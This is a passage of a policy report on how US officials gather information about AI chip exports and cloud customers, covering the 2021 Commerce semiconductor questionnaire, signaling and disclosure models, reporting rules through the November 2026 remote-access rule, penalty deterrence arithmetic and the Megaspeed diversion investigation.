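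Companies shared information selectively. The table combines details from Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021), Kim Hyewon's *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data*, Bloomberg, and Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor·Kia Submit Semiconductor Data to US Department of Commerce*.

| Company | What it supplied | What it withheld |
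|---|---|---|
| TSMC | A public form with each chip type's share of production and revenue in 2019 and 2020, and two confidential documents | Customer-specific information; the public form also left out inventories and the main bottlenecks |
| Samsung | Data that it marked entirely confidential | Customer information and, reportedly, inventory levels |
| SK Hynix | Inventory by type of industry, with some data marked confidential | Inventory by product and sensitive customer information |
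| Hyundai and Kia | Data on their US production, with sensitive parts confidential | Data on their other subsidiaries, including those in South Korea |

Samsung said it had consulted the US Commerce Department before leaving customer information out of its submission. ETNews counted 67 submissions around the deadline. About 40 were public, and most of those contained no customer information. More than 150 companies eventually responded.

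Some public answers were quite frank. The Dutch manufacturer Philips disclosed that it had delayed 13% of its production and that finding scarce parts took 12 to 18 months instead of the usual three, SemiWiki reported. The German chipmaker Infineon blamed its customers' habit of ordering parts just in time and suggested a shared platform where companies could report their demand anonymously.

### What Commerce could conclude

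Commerce published its findings on January 25, 2022, in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. The department identified the main problem as a lack of factory capacity for processing wafers and listed the scarcest products, mostly older types of chip for cars, medical devices and power management. The list is probably the most reliable part of the results, because buyers who could not get a chip had good reason to tell Commerce which one they needed.

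The figure that received the most attention was weaker. Commerce reported that the median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. But according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, that median came from only 25 chip users, and it covered only the products that buyers found hardest to obtain. *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain* omitted the limit to hard-to-obtain products and called the figure "the median inventory of chips." A carmaker with three days' supply of one scarce controller might have had months' supply of everything else.

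Raimondo also listed as a key finding that the vast majority of chip factories were running above 90% of capacity. Commerce's chart of factory use credits its data to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group. The association's members were lobbying for $52 billion in subsidies, which Commerce also wanted Congress to approve. In its press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, the department presented the findings as a reason to pass the bill containing the subsidies. The factories may well have been full, but neither the association nor Commerce had much reason to look for evidence that they were not.

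Commerce learned least about hoarding, one of its original concerns. Raimondo said the responses showed no evidence of it, as Shepardson (2022) reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*. A few months earlier, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had said in an interview that hoarding was making the shortage worse, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Officials could have used the questionnaire to test his claim by comparing a seller's list of top customers with the stocks those customers reported, but they could not do this without customer names. A median also hides a few buyers with large stocks, and a company that was stockpiling could have declined to answer. Unless the confidential filings held more than the companies admitted, Raimondo's statement meant only that no company had volunteered evidence of hoarding.

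Raimondo acknowledged that "in a few instances" Commerce had not received what it needed and said officials would follow up company by company. She would not say which companies had complied, so outsiders cannot judge how complete the data were.

### Claims that officials cannot check

Economists have studied when a listener should believe an informed party with interests of its own. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, most of their models fall into two groups. In some, nobody can verify the informed party's claims, so it can say anything. In others, the listener can verify the claims, so the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie.

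Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, developed the standard model of unverifiable claims. Suppose an official sets a limit on how many AI chips a seller may ship to a country next year, and wants the limit to match the demand from legitimate data centers. The seller knows that demand, but the official knows only that it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100,000 chips. The seller wants a limit 5,000 chips above demand. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the limit and its preferred number.

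The official cannot trust an exact number from the seller. If the official did, the seller would add 5,000 to the true figure. The official would then learn to subtract 5,000, and the seller would add more. But the seller can credibly say which of a few broad ranges demand falls in. To exaggerate, the seller would have to claim the next range up, which could lead the official to set a limit higher than even the seller wants.

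The number of credible ranges depends on *b*, the gap between the two sides' preferences as a fraction of the whole scale. In the standard case there can be at most *N* distinct messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which:

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

In the example, *b* is 5,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05. The seller can send three credible messages, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but not four, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive that each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 20,000 chips here.

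| Seller's message | True demand (chips) | Limit the official sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 13,300 | 6,700 |
| "Medium" | 13,300 to 46,700 | 30,000 |
| "High" | 46,700 to 100,000 | 73,300 |

A seller with a true demand of 10,000 chips would like a limit of 15,000. If it truthfully reports "low," it gets 6,700, 8,300 too few. If it exaggerates and reports "medium," it gets 30,000, 15,000 too many, so it tells the truth. The "high" range is the widest, so the official learns least when the seller reports large demand, which is the direction in which the seller wants to exaggerate.

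Even three crude messages are useful. Without advice, the official would set the limit at 50,000 chips, with a root-mean-square error of about 28,900 from true demand. Three messages reduce the error to about 12,600. The benefit shrinks as the gap between the seller's and the official's preferences grows. Three messages are possible only if the gap is below about 8,300 chips, and two only if it is below 25,000. If the gap is 25,000 or more (*b* of 0.25 or above), some sellers just below any line the official draws between "low" and "high" will claim to be above it, so the official learns nothing.

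The gap between the adviser's and the listener's interests can also change with the news. Jain and Roy study a head office that takes advice from a regional manager who wants to expand more than head office does, especially when demand looks strong. In one example, the manager can make five credible distinctions after a report of weak demand and none after a report of strong demand. Chip sellers are probably similar. A boom in AI spending raises what a seller gains from a generous export limit, so its advice may become less credible just as officials have more licenses to decide. Jain and Roy also point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores all advice and the adviser has no reason to say anything informative.

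Real companies have more reason to be truthful than the seller in this model, who makes one statement and faces no penalty for lying. Knowingly making a false statement to a US agency is a crime even when the answer is voluntary, and a company that applies for export licenses every year would suffer if BIS stopped trusting it. These pressures discourage outright lies more than vague or incomplete answers. In the 2021 questionnaire, buyers' estimates of how many chips they would buy without a shortage were almost impossible to disprove, and buyers hoping for a bigger share of scarce supply had a reason to overstate them. Officials could reasonably believe that such buyers wanted more chips than they were getting, but not the amounts they reported.

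### Claims that officials can check

A company is less able to mislead officials who can check its evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that in that case officials may not need to demand the evidence, because they can assume that any evidence a company withholds is unfavorable.

Suppose a chip seller has audited its customers in a country and knows what share of its chips are still where they should be. Every result from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the seller wants officials to think the share is high. It can show them the audit or keep quiet, but it cannot forge the result. If officials assumed that silent sellers had an average result of 50%, every seller with a better result would publish it. The silent sellers would then average 25%, so those with results between 25% and 50% would publish too. This repeats until only sellers with the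 very worst results have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling often fails in practice. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews the two standard explanations, one of which is that disclosure can harm a company, so it may keep quiet even about a fairly good result. This fits Samsung's omission of customer names in 2021. Naming its customers would have broken its contracts whether or not any of them was hoarding, so Commerce could not treat the omission as a sign of guilt. Commerce accepted figures by industry instead, which made the omission even less informative.

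The other explanation comes from the accounting scholar Ronald Dye, who pointed out in 1985 that the listener may not know whether the company has any information. A seller with a bad audit can then act like one that never did an audit, and a seller that never did one has a hard time proving it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies being unable to prove a lack of evidence as a common reason why unraveling fails in several models.

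Dye's model also shows how much a company can hide. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) restates the result that a company publishes anything above a cutoff and withholds everything below it. The cutoff falls as the company becomes more likely to have the information. In the audit example, if *p* is the probability that the seller has done an audit, the cutoff is √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)). If officials think there is a 75% chance that an audit exists, the seller can hide any result below 33%. At 96% it can hide results below 17%, and at 99% only those below 9%.

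Officials have a practical reason to find out which records a company keeps before asking what is in them. A cloud provider needs billing records to get paid, so it cannot plausibly claim to have none, and officials can fairly be suspicious if it refuses to discuss a customer's usage without a good reason. A chipmaker that sold its products through distributors can more plausibly say that it does not know where they are now. This may even be true, because it chose not to look. A seller that expects an embarrassing audit can skip it so that there is no result to hide, and officials would then find nothing even if they had the power to demand documents.

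### The case for voluntary sharing

Voluntary requests are fast. The Commerce Department published its findings four months after its questions. By comparison, the Senate passed its version of the chip subsidy bill in June 2021, but President Biden did not sign a final law until August 2022. An agency that waited for Congress to create a reporting duty could easily miss the problem it wanted to study. Voluntary requests can also reach companies abroad. Chipmakers from Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and Israel responded in 2021, although the United States could have tried to compel answers only from those with operations on its territory.

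Companies also know things that officials would not think to ask about. A compulsory form usually collects fixed items so that officials can compare the answers and enforce the requirement to provide them. BIS's voluntary questionnaire included open questions, such as what single change would most increase a company's ability to supply chips in the next six months. The answers could point officials to a problem they had not asked about. Officials can also learn of such problems through advisory committees and private briefings, where an engineer can explain that a proposed limit on chip performance would be easy to design around. The engineer's employer may prefer a different limit for commercial reasons, but officials can ask its competitors about the claim.

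Companies share information more readily when it will be kept confidential. In 2021, chipmakers that would never publish their inventories for investors and competitors to see could report them to the US Commerce Department on restricted pages. Companies that regard officials as partners may also tell them about a suspicious order before anyone asks.

Commerce's 2021 request only partly supports this case, because it was voluntary mainly in form. Months of friendly meetings had produced little, and companies responded after Raimondo threatened to compel them. It is impossible to separate the effect of her threat from that of her phone calls, the promise of confidentiality and the decision to stop insisting on customer names. That last concession should worry export officials, because Commerce got good answers about shortages, which companies wanted it to fix, but gave up the information that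 matters most for catching diversion.

Voluntary requests also depend on knowing whom to ask. Raimondo could call the head of every major chipmaker within two weeks because there were so few of them. No official could do that with every small cloud company that rents out AI chips, and a company that is hiding who really owns its customer has little reason to disclose it.

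## Compulsory reporting on chips and cloud customers

Since October 2023, the US government has tried five times to make companies report on AI chips and the people who use them, each time targeting a different kind of company. President Biden's administration started with AI developers and then turned to cloud providers. BIS later added foundries, sellers with licenses to ship chips to China and, in November 2026, any exporter whose chips go to a foreign data center.

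### Developers and cloud providers

In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, the law Raimondo had threatened to use against chipmakers two years earlier. Developers of the most powerful AI models had to describe their training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The thresholds were 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster, about the peak rate of 100,000 H100s.

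BIS surveyed companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it expected to cross either threshold within six months, and BIS would then send it detailed questions. BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, a small burden for firms that spend billions on chips. BIS did not propose inspections. If a developer rented its cluster, BIS could have compared its answers with the cluster owner's, but a developer that owned its cluster would have been the only source for both reports.

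President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. A provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, find out who ultimately owned the account, and require its foreign resellers to do the same. It would certify its identification program to Commerce once a year and report any foreign customer who rented compute to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would keep all other customer information in its own files.

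The proposed rule came close to giving cloud providers the record-keeping and verifying roles that Heim and colleagues wanted for them, but it relied on identity data, which customers can easily falsify. Commerce took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

### Foundries

Few foundries can make advanced chips, so BIS has few companies to watch at the manufacturing stage. In October 2024, news emerged that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which denied doing business with Huawei.

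The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a rule on foundries and packagers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-center chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. One way was to show that the designer had BIS's approval or came from Taiwan or another partner country. Another was for the foundry or an approved packager to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. Foundries also had to send BIS quarterly reports on designers that qualified by location alone.

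An attestation about transistors is easier to check than one about a customer, because BIS can buy the finished product and have a laboratory take it apart. A teardown of this kind revealed the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor. However, this check is possible only after the chips have left the factory.

In November 2026 BIS extended the rule as part of its remote-access package. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the change removed two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in China, in several other groups of countries or in five places that BIS considers prone to diversion. These designers now generally need BIS's approval or authorization, and the foundry must check where the designer's parent company is headquartered as well as the designer's own address. Honest designers may also lose business. Israeli designers cannot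 qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### H200 sales to China

The January 2026 conditions for H200 licenses, published in the Federal Register (2026), cap a seller's sales to China and Macau at 50% of its American shipments, which gives the seller a reason to overstate those shipments. If Nvidia overstated them by 50,000 chips, it could ship another 25,000 to China. Nvidia could also overstate them by mistake when it sells through server makers.

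Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The Chinese buyer has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorized users from logging in remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The exporter would have to get most of that list from the Chinese buyer.

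BIS requires independent verification of one item, the chips' performance. Before export, a laboratory in the United States with no financial stake in the companies involved must test the chips to confirm that they perform as described in the license application. This guards against a seller shipping a more powerful chip than its license allows, but it cannot establish who will use the chip later.

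BIS has had little chance to learn how well the conditions work. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most powerful AI chips, but they apparently could rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that has been binding since November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

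The main provision concerns data centers outside the United States that give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An exporter that knows its chips are going to such a data center needs a license. A restricted company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* converts the threshold into hardware:

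| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. Biden's 2023 order applied to clusters more than 130 times as powerful. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts if they use as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus.

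A customer just under the threshold can still do useful work. At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed, 757 H100s would perform about 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so training a model to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would take about 15 months. The same chips could also answer many user requests with a finished model.

BIS adds up the capacity of separate sites if their operators have linked them into a single pool, including over digital networks. This stops a cloud company from splitting its Chinese business between two connected buildings, but it does not obviously stop a customer from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. The customer would struggle to train one large model across ten sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model on all of them.

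The new provision does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. The January 2024 cloud proposal would have identified customers such as a Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia.

### Exporters as collectors

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter has to obtain information about the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks, which must cover whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort not to find out.

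Suppose an American server maker plans to ship 1,600 H200s to a cloud company in Japan. They add up to 25.3 million TPP, so the license requirement would apply if restricted companies could use slightly under half of them. The server maker asks the cloud company for the results of its customer checks, and one of four things can happen:

- The checks show no restricted customers. The server maker ships without a license, tells the buyer that a later change of use may need one, and keeps the records.
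- The checks show that a Chinese-owned customer will use 900 of the chips. The server maker applies for a license, and BIS decides the case on its merits.
- The cloud company refuses to answer or cannot. BIS then presumes that the server maker knew of a prohibited use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.
- The cloud company gives a false but convincing answer. The server maker ships the chips and has probably not broken the rule, because it did not know.

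The presumption in the third case gives legal force to Grossman and Milgrom's argument that officials should assume the worst about evidence a company withholds. It also addresses Dye's objection that a silent company may have no evidence, because BIS treats "being unable to provide" information the same way as refusing. A data center can no longer avoid trouble by not checking its customers. The presumption has no effect on the fourth case, because a dishonest operator will give a false answer rather than none.

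With this rule, BIS has in effect delegated the collection of official information to exporters. Exporters decide what to ask, whether the answers are good enough and when a doubt is resolved, even though they want to keep these buyers. Much of what they collect stays in their own files. A seller that turns away a suspicious buyer does not need a license, so BIS may never hear about the attempt, and the buyer can go to another seller.

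The table shows what BIS receives without having to ask.

| Transaction | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| Chips for a data center that will give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP | A license application |
| Chips for a local company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A license application |
| Chips for an American company in those five countries | A monthly report |
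| Chips for a Japanese cloud company with no known restricted customers | Nothing |
| Computing for a restricted company's recommender system only | A filing that claims the exemption |

BIS had once planned a more direct method. In October 2024 it created a program to approve foreign data centers in advance, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Approved data centers might have to admit American inspectors, and BIS could bar them from supplying too much computing power to companies of concern. BIS abolished the program in the November 2026 rule. With 25 enforcement officials overseas, it could not have inspected many sites, but inspectors would have reported to BIS rather than to a company trying to make a sale.

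Nvidia now also requires partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. A partner could meet the 51% condition and still exceed the new BIS threshold. For example, a cloud company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times as many as BIS allows without a license.

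### Reports attached to the exemptions

The regular reports come mainly from companies that want an exemption. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports every month. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

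These reports should give BIS a good count of the chips that Microsoft, Google and other American companies install in the five countries. BIS could compare the reports with the companies' own statements and local import records. But the companies are not explicitly required to report which customers rent the chips remotely, even though the rule is mainly about that information. BIS still depends on each cloud company's KYC checks to identify those customers.

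BIS also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products to show in an online shop. A company that relies on this exemption must file a report online. The exemption does not cover systems that contain generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

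An outsider would struggle to check such a claim. Chinese internet companies run both recommender systems and chatbots, and a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's would help only if the customer were secretly training a model.

A foreign data center that was already above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face export restrictions. In early 2027, BIS will therefore receive its first useful sample of who rents American chips abroad, if operators come forward. But operators that expect a refusal have a reason to stay silent and hope that no supplier asks.

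### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight reported that BIS now says the rule always covered a data center abroad if a restricted company used more than half of the center's computing power, and that BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

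The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. A cloud company that relied on those opinions will not want to report a violation it believes never happened, so BIS may learn little about past rentals from voluntary disclosures.

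The legal basis for the new provision is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate this kind of service. The article also cites BIS's announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its authority, the duties of foreign operators that rent out chips they already own would be the most vulnerable. Exporters' duties are probably safer, since they concern shipments of hardware, which BIS has long regulated.

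The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment if the access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by early December.

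Eastland reported that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. These include the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on where exported chips are, but not the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers.

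### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia hosts many of the data centers that concern BIS. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The ministry has admitted that it lacks data on the data centers' China-based customers, whose names are hard to obtain because operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers.

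Officials could check the two planned disclosures against each other. At Colossus's ratio of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, an operator that reported importing 10,000 H100s should use about 15 megawatts when the chips are busy. If it used only 5 megawatts, officials would have reason to ask whether the rest of the chips were idle, still in boxes or in another country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. With figures for imports, exports and electricity, the ministry could estimate how many chips are in the country without relying on any one company's count.

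None of this would identify the customers, at least as the minister described the plan. Under the American remote-access rule, an American server maker may therefore have seen a Malaysian data center's customer checks when the Malaysian government has not.

The confidentiality agreements could also make the American rule harder to apply. A Malaysian law requiring operators to name their customers would normally give the operators a good defense against a breach-of-contract claim. An American exporter's request may not, because it comes from a supplier rather than the operator's own government. An operator could refuse for this reason alone, and BIS would still presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Honest operators can avoid the problem by adding a consent clause to new contracts, but they would have to renegotiate existing ones.

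### When a false report pays

A company that is deciding whether to lie to BIS can compare the profit from the sale with the likely penalty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for a violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction. For any large chip sale, the cap is therefore twice the value of the sale.

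Take a chipmaker with a $2 billion sale that would bring $1.2 billion in profit. It knows that the data center will serve restricted companies, and it can make the sale only by reporting that it won't. The maximum penalty is $4 billion. If *p* is the probability that BIS detects the lie, the lie pays on average when:

$1.2 billion > *p* × $4 billion

That is true whenever *p* is below 30%. The break-even probability is always half the profit margin. The size of the sale does not matter, because the maximum penalty grows with it. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

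| Situation, for a $2 billion sale | Gain from lying | Loss if caught | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker with a 60% margin, maximum penalty | $1.2 billion | $4 billion | 30% |
| The same, but a court also takes the profit | $1.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 23% |
| The same as the first row, but BIS would have granted half of such licenses | $0.6 billion | $4 billion | 15% |
| Server maker with a 10% margin, maximum penalty | $0.2 billion | $4 billion | 5% |

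The chipmaker is the hardest company to deter from filing a false report, because it earns the most on each sale. A server maker risks the same fine but has much less to gain, so its customer information may be more trustworthy. The third row shows that a company has less reason to lie when it has a fair chance of getting a license honestly.

A 30% chance of detection would be hard to achieve. If an investigation has a 50% chance of uncovering a hidden owner, BIS would have to investigate 60% of sales. It could do that for $2 billion deals, which are rare, but not for shipments of a few hundred chips.

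Actual penalties are often far below the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales of about $1.1 billion to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. At that rate, the penalty on the $2 billion chip sale would be about $545 million, and the chipmaker would still profit even if BIS caught it every time. BIS said the Seagate penalty was more than double the company's estimated profit on the sales, so it was large enough to deter a company with disk-drive margins.

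The calculation leaves out several things that discourage lying. Executives who willfully break export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can charge more than one violation for the same scheme, and it can bar a company from exporting altogether. If a fifth of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-center revenue came from exports, a three-week ban would cost it about $4 billion in sales. But officials would hesitate to ban Nvidia from exporting, because that would also cut off supply to allied countries and to American cloud companies that operate abroad. They could ban a small reseller more freely.

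A foreign data center that lies to its supplier may have no property in the United States for BIS to seize, and its main risk is losing access to American chips. That would ruin a company that plans to keep growing, but one that has already bought all the chips it needs has little to fear. The supplier, having believed the lie, would probably owe no penalty.

### Industry objections and replies

Holland & Knight calls the new rule a significant compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data centers and cloud providers. Tracing the ultimate owners of one customer can take a lawyer days if the ownership runs through several countries, and a provider with thousands of accounts cannot do this for all of them.

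Much of the cost is avoidable. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s can have at most 13 customers who each use 758 or more, and it could afford to check 13 customers carefully. But BIS asks whether restricted persons own or control *any* of the data center's customers, with no minimum size. BIS could drop the smallest accounts at little risk, since it would take 76 customers with ten H100s each to reach the 758-chip threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity, so these requirements may still change.

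Privacy is a stronger objection because the information goes to suppliers. A cloud company's customer list is one of its most valuable secrets. Google sells its TPU systems to other data-center operators and also runs one of the largest clouds, so a rival that bought them abroad might have to show Google evidence about its own customers. Nvidia would learn which customers were growing fastest at the cloud companies it supplies. The exporter could ask for a summary instead of a list, but BIS expects enough information to verify compliance, and a one-line assurance probably won't be enough.

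An independent auditor could examine the list and give the supplier only a conclusion. Data centers could also report directly to BIS, which has a legal duty to protect the business information that companies submit under the export control law. Either method would keep customer names away from competitors. Direct reporting would also let BIS search the lists for customers who rent under several names, but BIS would need better data systems than Senate staff found in 2024.

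Companies also argue that they know too little about what customers do to be responsible for it. Holland & Knight points out that BIS expects exporters to consider whether a customer from an unrestricted country is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company. A server maker can't tell, and the data center that rents out the machines may not be able to either. The usual reply is that BIS requires a license only when the exporter has knowledge of such training, so an exporter that asks sensible questions and gets sensible answers is safe. Even then, BIS doesn't get the information it lacks.

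The exporter's knowledge also goes out of date. It checks the data center's customers when it ships the chips, but those chips may run for five years while the customers change. After delivery, whoever owns or operates the data center must apply for any new license, and the exporter has to check again only when that company orders more chips.

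## Megaspeed: when the seller inspects its own customer

Well before BIS told exporters to ask who uses a foreign data center, Nvidia was inspecting Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought about $2 billion worth of its chips. US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China, while Nvidia said repeatedly that it had found no diversion. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced charges against the company.

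Much of the public account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The table separates those reports from what the US government has put on the record and what witnesses have told Congress.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Megaspeed buys about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips | Press report |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation of Megaspeed | US government statement |
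| September 2024 | US officials see chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center | Press report citing officials |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records | US government statement |
| May 2025 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is "no evidence" of diversion | Public remark |
| June 2025 | American agents and Singaporean police check Megaspeed | US government statement |
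| June or October 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | US government statement (June); Nvidia's top lawyer (October) |
| October 2025 | Nvidia says it has found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips | Company statement |
| November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice Departments describe their investigation, and Commerce blacklists Megaspeed | US government statement |
| December 2026 | Huang tells senators that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips to China | Sworn testimony |

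### Chips still in boxes

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state-backed investors. Its chief executive, Alice Huang, was little known in the industry and is not related to Jensen Huang.

The $2 billion figure comes from a New York Times investigation of October 2025. udn's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, describes how Megaspeed bought the chips in batches over about a year and supplied them to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Chinese companies may have used them remotely. Such use would not necessarily have been illegal, but Megaspeed could have broken US law if it bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

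In September 2024, American officials visited a Malaysian data center used by Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, and saw some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected that the chips were bound for China but had no firm evidence. The boxes alone did not show that the chips would be shipped elsewhere. Customers often leave Nvidia's computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, Huang told senators, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

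The quickest way to tell them apart would have been to get the serial numbers from the sellers and visit again a few months later. Commerce investigators did not ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed until May 2025, about eight months after the visit. If Megaspeed spread its purchases evenly over the year, it bought about three-quarters of the chips, worth $1.5 billion, after American officials saw the boxes.

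In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed this in a joint statement. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* dates the statement to November 16, 2026, while the trade publication MeriTalk gives November 17. The departments do not appear to have said what the agents counted or found. Singaporean officers have no authority in Malaysia or Indonesia, where most of the chips had reportedly gone, so the agents may have learned more about Megaspeed's management than about its hardware.

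Singapore has been more specific about its own inquiry. Police there found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

### What Nvidia told the public

Jensen Huang made his "no evidence" remark the same month Commerce asked Nvidia for its records. He argued that the systems were too heavy to smuggle, since a rack of Blackwell chips weighs nearly two tons.

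A rack is too heavy to smuggle in a suitcase, but a smuggler can ship it with false paperwork on the same trucks and planes that carry ordinary freight to data centers. Shipping also costs little compared with the cargo. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, servers included, a rack of 72 chips is worth about $2.9 million, so a smuggler who paid $50,000 to move it would spend less than 2% of its value.

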